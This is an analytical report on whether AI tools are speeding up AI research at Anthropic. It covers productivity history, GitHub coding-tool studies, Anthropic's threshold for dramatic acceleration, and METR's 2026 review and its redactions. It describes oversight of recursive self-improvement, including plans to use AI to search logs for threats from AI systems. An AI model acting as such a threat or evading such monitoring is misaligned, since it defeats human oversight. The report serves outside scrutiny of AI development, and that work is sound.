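Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But in 1899, according to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

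Factory design was much of the reason. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory ran every machine from one huge engine, through belts that all turned at the same speed. Owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel but changed nothing else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates this whole change to between 1880 and 1930 and finds that it let factories produce more from the same labour and capital.

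The gains from electrification eventually appeared in the statistics. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) link a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to the electric factory. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing. A change this broad is hard to explain by luck in one or two industries.

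### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that measured productivity follows a J-curve as an economy reorganises around an important new technology. Firms first pay for new processes, training and software that official statistics mostly don't count as output, so measured productivity dips. It rises later, when the firms benefit from that investment.

Suppose a factory has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. For a year, the owner takes ten of them off production to redesign the factory. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops 10%, even though the ten workers are doing something valuable. The next year, all 100 return to production and make 1.2 units each. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 0.9 to 1.2 units per worker, but the factory is only 20% more productive than it was before the redesign. The statistics therefore understate productivity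 during the redesign and overstate its growth afterwards.

The same could happen at an AI company that moves a tenth of its researchers to building tools for AI agents. Its models would improve a little more slowly until the tools were ready, and no one could tell why from the models' scores alone.

### From writing code to releasing software

The gap between individual gains and totals is clearest in software, because programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They looked at three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types; interactive agents such as Claude Code, which edit files while the programmer supervises; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and return finished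 changes. They compared each adopter's output with that of a similarly active programmer from exactly one year earlier.

The table shows the summed estimated effects of all three generations. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept changes into a project, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
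|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These figures are sums of separate estimates, partly from different people, so they don't describe a typical programmer. The figure for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. People may adopt a tool just as they enter a busy period, but this probably explains only a small part of the gains. Programmers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% for those who adopted interactive agents.

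Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links. Someone still has to review code, combine it with other work and decide when it is ready, and having more code does little to replace that effort. In their model, if one stage produces G times as much as before and people put the same effort into the next stage, then:

gain at the next stage = (0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so code and human effort are poor substitutes. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many changed files, compared with a measured 1.51. If AI could write unlimited code, G^(−3) would be zero, and the number of changed files would rise by only 59%. Repeating the calculation through the remaining stages gives about 9% more releases.

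On this model, the 10% increase in releases among autocomplete users was nearly all that extra code alone could bring. Interactive agents added a further 20%, probably because they also helped with later stages. The formula's two numbers were fitted to just five results, and the model ignores the possibility that programmers spend less time writing and more time reviewing. But it shows how a large gain at one stage can coexist with a small one at the end.

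Merged pull requests across GitHub rose well above their earlier trend from early 2025, when interactive agents arrived, and the number of new projects rose less. New iPhone apps went from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps did not increase, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or they may be competing for the same limited attention, in which case individual gains would cancel out.

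Other counts suggest that little of this comes from AI. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that new Python software packages from 2014 had 6 versions in their first year, those from 2019 had 10, and those released after ChatGPT had 13. More than half of that increase came before modern AI coding tools. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

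### How much research does eight times the code imply?

The same question applies to code output within Anthropic. In the calculation described earlier, Kwa estimates how much more research the extra code produces from the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. He prefers a share of one half, which gives a labour uplift of √8, or about 2.8, even if AI helps with nothing else.

The calculated uplift is between 2.75 and 2.91 whether code substitutes well or poorly for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers with fast coding tools will spend the time they save on other things, so an eightfold rise in code would mean that AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast. If it substitutes well, researchers will spend more time coding, and a speedup of about five times would be enough to produce the same rise.

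Kwa concedes that the extra code may be worth less than the old code. In a METR trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range cuts Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps more with routine code than with important code, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Staff may also write things they would not have bothered with before, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

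The GitHub figures are a reason for a lower estimate. Kwa's basic formula would turn a 17-fold rise in lines of code into a fourfold uplift, but the GitHub programmers worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. The comparison is a little unfair to Kwa, because many of those programmers were occasional contributors, who gain the most in percentage terms, and because code for an experiment can be useful without being released. Still, lines of code can clearly rise much faster than the results people want from them. If Anthropic's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what would remain after trimming is nearly worthless, then eight times as much code is only about 2.7 times as much useful code, and the uplift is about 1.6.

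The two studies also seem to disagree about substitution. Kwa thinks the elasticity at Anthropic must be at least 0.5. With the 0.25 from GitHub, his formula would imply that AI makes coding about 270 times as fast and that staff spend less than 2% of their time on it. Both could be right, because Kwa's elasticity describes how researchers divide their time between coding and other work, while the GitHub estimate describes how each stage of production depends on the one before. Even at 0.25, Kwa's uplift would be about 2.5, so whether the extra code is useful matters much more than the elasticity.

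Under the research model described earlier, with equal exponents, an uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That is 4 to 6 extra points a year on the ECI, about the smallest change that a year of monthly releases could reveal. An uplift of 1.6 would add too little to detect. An eightfold increase in code is therefore compatible with a nearly straight capability trend, even without a long delay or hidden output.

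### Do AI companies resemble electric factories?

Individual gains may be missing from the totals because other steps limit how much work gets finished. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Experiments also need chips, however quickly an agent can set them up. If researchers can prepare four times as many experiments but have the chips to run only twice as many, the rest must wait, although the company can choose to run the most promising half.

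Reorganisation takes time as well. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code before it is merged. In the company's test on past changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. This frees some human attention, but companies have to find such arrangements by trial and error, as factory owners did.

AI companies also do work that capability scores don't measure. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. This helped customers, but fixing errors in a service doesn't make the next model more capable.

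The comparison with electricity is much weaker on timing. Motors needed about twenty years to go from 5% to half of factory power, while Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in fifteen months. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI companies also get new models before their customers do, and they don't have to wait for old factory buildings to wear out. A delay of a year between better tools and better models is plausible, though not one of decades, because research, training and testing all take time.

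Mismeasurement is also a less convincing explanation at companies that run every new model through the same tests and record what their staff do. One company's gains don't cancel out another's, as they do between airlines, because a better Claude doesn't lower GPT's score. But the growing difficulty of finding new ideas can offset AI's help, and could also be keeping papers per author flat.

The J-curve predicts a dip, and the public record shows none between late 2024 and mid-2026. That isn't strong evidence against the J-curve, because a company that lost a tenth of its progress to reorganisation would fall behind by only about 1.5 points a year. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled, the gains are no longer missing at that company, only at the public frontier.

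### When the paradox becomes an excuse

Someone who believes that AI is speeding up progress can use the Solow paradox to explain away any flat trend. If scores don't rise faster, they can say the gains are delayed, uncounted, cancelled out, or small. Each explanation is reasonable, but it is useful only if evidence could show it to be wrong.

| Explanation for a missing effect | What would count against it |
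|---|---|
| Delay | Progress is no faster a year or two after staff adopt the tools and reorganise around them |
| Mismeasurement | Broader tests, including tests of judgement and cost, show the same pace as the old ones |
| Harder ideas cancel AI's help | Companies with much weaker AI tools keep pace on the same compute and staff |
| The effect is too small | Careful measurements find a labour uplift of five or more, and the trend still doesn't move |

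Delay can explain the missing gains only for a limited time. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by early 2026, so with a lag of about a year, the effect should be clear in models released by the end of 2027. The surge in the company's spending on compute will reach models at about the same time, so a faster trend alone won't show which of the two caused it. If the trend doesn't speed up despite both, that would be strong evidence that the gains in coding had done little for research.

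Companies could also look for the bottleneck directly. If review is holding research back, finished code should pile up waiting for review. If chips are the constraint, experiments should wait longer to run, and extra compute should help teams that use AI heavily more than teams that don't. If researchers with plenty of compute and no queue for review still produced no more useful improvements than before, AI probably never sped up their research much.

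## How does Anthropic test its own progress for an effect of AI?

Anthropic compares how fast its models' scores rose before and after a chosen date, then judges whether AI caused the difference. In November 2026 it told investors that it had met its own threshold for a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. It based that decision on what it expects from future models, and the public can check very little of the evidence.

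### What counts as a doubling

The threshold is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic can reach it in two ways. One is to build models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

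- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without that help.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

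The policy includes a worked example of progress at twice the normal rate. If training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as in two normal years. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling of effective compute, the gain would be about 14 points in the normal year and about 29 in the faster one.

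On the plainest reading, the first condition requires both the progress multiplier and the acceleration ratio to reach 2. If a company's index used to rise 15 points a year, now rises 30, and would rise 20 without AI, the ratio is 2 but the multiplier is only 1.5. The company does not meet the condition, even though AI supplies 10 of the 15 extra points. Cotra's summary of the policy uses only the acceleration ratio, and on that reading she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

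Using the fastest sustained rate as the baseline keeps a slow period, such as the year after GPT-4, from making ordinary progress look like an acceleration. The sustained rate must cover at least three model generations, but it is hard to find three that predate AI's help with the work. If each new whole version number counts as a generation, three generations run from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 4 in May 2025, when Anthropic's staff already had Claude Code. Including the months when staff had Claude Code in the baseline makes AI's contribution look smaller than it is.

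In its July revision, Anthropic also decided that steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have slowed badly without AI. Its reason is that the forces slowing progress might keep cancelling AI's help, and the trend might never accelerate. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and it concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". AI may therefore be contributing a great deal even when Anthropic reports that it has not met the threshold.

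### From scores to a ratio

Anthropic first computes an AECI score for each model. The index combines public benchmarks with the company's internal ones, so the scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's. Todd could not get a clear explanation of why the two indexes differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more programming and autonomous tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch AI's. He thinks this makes Anthropic's index the better one to watch for a feedback loop, because programming and autonomous work matter most for AI research. Reinforcement learning also improves these skills readily.

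The next step is to choose a break date and fit one line to the models before it and another to the models after it:

ratio = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before the break

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published this calculation for several break dates. Two of them gave very different answers.

| Break placed at the release of | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
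|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by ten weeks more than doubled the ratio. With the later date, the second line covers only the two months up to Mythos Preview, so it depends almost entirely on that one model.

The shorter the second line, the more any error changes its slope. Suppose progress stayed at 15 points a year, but the newest model happened to land two points above the trend. Over two months, those two points make the second line's slope 12 points a year steeper, which gives a ratio of 1.8. Over a full year, they add 2 points a year to the slope, for a ratio of 1.13. Choosing the date after looking at the chart makes the problem worse, because scores seem to bend upwards where chance has pushed a few of them up.

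The policy's threshold does not specify a break date. One of the April ratios was just under 2 and the other was far above it, so the conclusion about Mythos Preview depended on what had caused the jump.

### What Anthropic concluded, from February to August

Anthropic publishes its judgments about the threshold in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests the company ran on it. A Risk Report, which comes out every few months, covers the risks from all of Anthropic's models.

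In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. The evidence included a survey of staff who used the model, which METR criticized for its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. More fundamentally, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

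METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that came out after the release, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* takes account of changes that Anthropic planned to make, and METR again judged the support inadequate.

In April, Anthropic concluded that human research explained the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview. It said that its interviews with the researchers were its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. Anthropic did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

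Anthropic also argued, from the survey in which staff reported a fourfold uplift, that AI's help was too small to have doubled progress. This survey had several of the weaknesses METR found in the February one. It was an informal poll on the company's messaging system, and 130 people chose to answer. They picked from fixed options, and the question gave an uplift of 1.25 as an example, which could have pulled answers towards that figure. Anthropic warned against expecting reliable numbers from quick reactions.

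In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be about as capable at AI research as Claude Mythos 5, not close to replacing the company's researchers, and below the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Anthropic was less confident in its August Risk Report, which covers models up to 15 July. It believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast as it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It rated the risk from automated research as low, though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, finds noticeably less conviction behind the rating. One reason is that the best models had saturated the company's most useful task-based tests. A test that every new model passes can't show whether the newest one is better, so the verdict has to rest more on the index and on what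 staff report.

Anthropic was still fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speedup of 2025, but it now also believed that AI had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going. These beliefs are compatible if the easy gains were running out. In the invented case above, a new training method might have raised the pace from 15 points a year to 30, and the pace would since have slipped back to 20 if AI had not made up the difference. A chart of scores would show one bend in 2025 and a straight line afterwards, with no sign that the cause had changed.

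### How close to 2 was the August estimate?

Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which had also seen the private version, calculated that the figures there implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on Anthropic's filings and reports.

"Less than 2" was therefore accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the ratio was to 2. On an index that used to rise about 15.5 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about half a point a year. A dozen or so models are too few to measure a slope that precisely, and the same data could easily have given a ratio of 2.1. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

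In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner notes that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question leaned towards thinking it had not. The dispute was fairly narrow, since both sides thought progress had sped up by nearly a factor of 2 and differed over how firmly Anthropic could rule out having crossed the threshold.

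In its February review, METR thought Anthropic had drawn a reasonable conclusion from poor evidence. The August review found that the company had better evidence, but that its public wording conveyed less acceleration than its private figures did.

### From "less than 2" to "met"

The first estimates published in the autumn were lower than 1.97. Zvi reports that Anthropic put the speedup at at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. These figures don't necessarily mean progress slowed after July. The 1.5 figure is a lower bound, and the August figure came from leading indicators, which may not have included the index.

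Adding recent internal models to the index raised METR's estimate again, to 1.9. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic later finished training two more, Models 3 and 4.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had to warn investors about risks in its share prospectus. Zinner compared three versions of the filing:

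- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it stated that it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

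In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, however, Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But the test is awkward to apply to a single model, which has no rate of progress. A system card can only report whether the scores up to and including the new model imply a doubling, and that answer can change a few months later even if the model stays the same.

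Anthropic had a good reason to let expectations count. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind the models that earned them is already finished, so a company that waited for a clear signal would make its safety decisions too late. But nobody outside the company can test a forecast before the date it refers to. Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its forecasts for future models were among the material it redacted from METR's public assessment.

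On 5 November, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy (post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A week later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the new determination on Anthropic's website. At the start of December, Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* described new safety measures that chief executive Dario Amodei had just announced, but mentioned no report on the company's pace. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the report had still not appeared.

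### How far can the test be trusted?

By autumn, the choice of break date affected the estimate less than it had in April. A break in October 2025 now had a full year of scores after it, so a single unusual model could no longer produce a ratio of 4. But there were still few models, and including a few internal ones moved the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

Internal models are also harder to date, because they have no release date to plot. An analyst might use the day training finished instead. If models normally come out two months after training, the newest scores would then appear two months too early compared with the rest. A gain of 15 points over twelve months would look like 15 points over ten months, or 18 points a year, and the ratio would be 1.2 even though nothing had sped up. Dating every model by the end of its training would avoid this. The Indian Express gives METR's dates for Models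 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October, but outsiders don't have the equivalent dates for most earlier models.

Attribution is the weakest step, because the scores don't show what caused the progress. Anthropic's published reasoning in April is also hard to reconcile with its determination in November. In April, the company estimated that AI could double overall progress only if it gave staff an uplift of roughly 40. By the autumn, staff who used the best internal model reported an uplift of about 12, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the April estimate was right, AI was still far from being able to double progress by itself. Anthropic may now think a smaller uplift is enough, expect the uplift to keep climbing, or think other causes supply part of the doubling. The policy allows for the last possibility, because AI need only plausibly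 account for a substantial part.

Anthropic itself also decides when the threshold takes effect. At that point it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work, use AI to search them for threats from both staff and AI systems, and carry out ambitious security projects. The threshold also helps define what the policy calls a "highly capable" model. If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it has committed to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. A company could be tempted to put off deciding that the threshold has taken effect. But a company selling shares may also want investors to know how fast it is improving, so it isn't clear whether self-interest favors an earlier or later decision.

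Outside review is the main protection against either bias. Under the policy, external reviewers can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they must publish their opinion of the company's redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic must brief on its risk assessments, has been able to request a review since April. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August Risk Report. METR reviewed the automated-research section anyway, as part of its larger study of the company, and published its findings twelve weeks after the report. By then Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4, and the public learned nearly four months late that the company might have crossed the threshold in July.

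The next readings will be harder to interpret because Anthropic is now deliberately slowing itself down. According to Mathur, it has postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January and is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. At 29 points a year, a six-week delay would mean a loss of up to 3.3 points, though other research will make up some of that. A slope measured across the winter could fall below the doubling even if AI helped with each week's research as much as before.

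## What did METR find at Anthropic in October 2026?

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. The published evidence gives good reason to think Anthropic's progress sped up, but it is much weaker on whether the pace doubled and how much of the change came from AI, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

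### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny. They wanted to know whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything would soon hold it back.

According to METR's summary, which Zvi quotes, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in different parts of training, and the history of algorithmic efficiency in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic also shared its headcount, which staff it credited with particular advances, how much code some research teams produced, and how much it spent on running AI agents. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff and met often with two researchers who, it believes, know more than anyone else at Anthropic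 about measuring AI's effect on research.

Outside analysts lack nearly all of this data. With figures for efficiency gains, staff and compute, METR could ask whether the gains had sped up by more than the added staff and compute would explain.

METR's access was limited. Anthropic refused a few requests because it thought the information too sensitive, and the interviews left out the most sensitive topics. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

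### The benchmark trend

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic gained about as much in the past year as in the previous two.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

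The assumption matters most for the newest models, which already solve most of the tasks. Solving some of the few tasks left counts as a large advance if they are far harder than the rest, but as a small one if they are only slightly harder. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so a growing part of the measured speedup depends on how much those last few tasks count in the index.

Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, reports that METR also tried different statistical methods and benchmarks, and left out certain models. Almost every version of the analysis showed progress about twice as fast as before, but the scores alone can't rule out a speedup of only 10%.

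Including Models 2, 3 and 4, which Anthropic had not released, raised the estimate from the company's published 1.7. METR could place them on the same timeline as the released models because it knew when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

### Why METR settled on about 2

METR's main figure is a judgement by the people who worked on the project, not a statistical estimate. Most of them thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and answers that a program or a model can grade. As a group, they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

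The judgement is also based partly on the evidence that METR could not publish, which Rodriguez says made the team take the doubling more seriously. The team had initially thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, so it was not trying to confirm something it already believed.

Anthropic's private estimate was similar. Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the confidential version of its August Risk Report. The company reportedly thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. The agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because METR and Anthropic were interpreting much of the same data.

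### How much METR attributed to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. Anthropic's training runs were still getting larger, but their growth had not accelerated. The finding does not cover experiment compute, whose growth could have accelerated.

Hiring is harder to rule out. One Anthropic researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. The company's workforce grew fastest in 2024, which seems too early to explain a speedup that began in late 2025, though new researchers take time to become useful. METR thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

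Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speedup, but that METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. The argument is convincing for a breakthrough, because the progress from a single new idea fades as researchers use up the easy gains, while AI's help keeps growing as the models improve. It is less convincing for hiring, which can continue year after year.

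The published evidence for AI as the main cause comes mostly from interviews. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another reported seeing the company find promising directions entirely because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see what worked. These accounts describe a plausible way for AI to speed up research, but the interviewees may not know how many of the extra experiments led to a better model.

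METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, which reprints an Associated Press story, quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this might soon change.

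The timing of the acceleration is weaker evidence that AI started it than it seems. Rodriguez notes that the faster trend seems to begin in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But a model that staff could use that month came from research done earlier in the year, so its help could have improved only later models. This is a further reason to think that something else began the acceleration.

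METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

### What 80% of a doubling means

The 80% share applies only to the increase in the pace of progress. It does not mean that AI made progress 80% faster than it would have been without AI, or that AI did 80% of the research. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, the increase is 1, of which AI supplies 0.8 and other causes 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace, so the progress multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

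More generally, if R is the acceleration ratio and a is AI's share of the increase:

progress multiplier = R ÷ (1 + (1 − a) × (R − 1))

The table applies this to the lowest and highest ratios that would not have surprised METR, its central judgement of 2, and the 1.4 it found when it included other developers' models.

| Acceleration ratio | Multiplier if AI's share is 50% | If 80% | If 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
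| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.14 | 3 |

AI's share of the increase affects the multiplier almost as much as the ratio of the new trend to the old. If the trend became twice as steep and AI caused half of the increase, the multiplier would be nearly the same as if the ratio were 1.4 and AI caused four fifths of the increase. At METR's 80% share, the trend would have to be about 2.7 times as steep as before for AI to have doubled the pace. METR's central figures therefore fall short of the threshold in Anthropic's policy, which on the plainest reading is a doubling relative to progress without AI.

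Doubling the old pace of about 15.5 points a year gives 31 points a year. About 12 of those would come from AI, and the company would have gained the other 19 without it.

This calculation assumes that AI gave no help before October 2025, although Anthropic's staff had used Claude Code since February of that year. If AI had already been adding 10% to the pace on average, today's pace without AI would be about 1.1 times the old pace, and the multiplier would be 1.8. Treating the doubling as the product of two factors, with AI's factor accounting for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, gives a multiplier of about 1.74. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the 80% figure.

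### Staff who say they work 12 times as fast

In October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The answers came from informal Slack polls in which people voted by adding emoji, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

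People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR showed in a randomised trial in early 2025, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%, so they believed they were working about 1.5 times as fast as they really were.

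Dividing 12 by 1.5 gives 8, but nobody knows whether the error is the same size when the tools are much better and the claimed gain is much larger. METR (2026) had already criticised the survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report, citing the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

A few high answers can also pull up the average. If eight people in a group of ten say 5 and two enthusiasts say 40, the average is 12, although most of the group reported less than half that. People who are excited about a model may be more likely to vote, too. According to Infobae, METR pointed out that an individual's gain is not a gain for the whole company.

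If the polled labour uplift of 12 were accurate, the research model described earlier, with equal weight on labour and experiment compute, implies that overall progress would at first be 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast. METR's figures imply that progress is about 1.7 times as fast, which would at first take an uplift of only 4 to 5.4. The polls therefore fit METR's conclusion only if staff overstate their gains by a factor of two or more, or if ideas have become harder to find and this has already offset some of AI's help, and both are likely.

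The polls are more useful for showing the direction of change. If people exaggerate by about the same factor each time, a doubling between two polls suggests that the newer model helped more. But different staff may have answered each poll, and the first Anthropic staff to use a new internal model are probably those with the most use for it.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could still publish its main conclusions, mark where Anthropic had made cuts, and describe how much those cuts mattered. It kept control of its methods and judgements.

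Anthropic removed the key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, the details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and the detailed description of the data it had shared. The estimates of algorithmic progress matter most here, because with them readers could test METR's attribution directly by checking whether algorithms improved faster while staff and compute grew as before.

Outsiders can see the AECI trend, the self-reports and a selection of staff remarks. They have to trust METR's claims that training compute did not accelerate and that the hidden evidence supports a doubling, and they can't check how METR arrived at 80%. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine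 it.

How far to trust METR depends partly on its incentives. It took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Even so, its companion review disputed Anthropic's confidence that the company's July models had not crossed the threshold.

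In the post that ETV Bharat reprints, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the cuts. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

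His argument is strong for technical details, such as which training methods had improved. It is weaker for an overall figure, such as how much faster algorithmic efficiency was rising, because that would tell a rival little about how to achieve the same gains. Both of McCandlish's reasons also favour Anthropic's business, so outsiders can't tell which one led to a particular cut. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Zvi agreed that legislators should read the full report.

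### Why the true figure may be lower or higher

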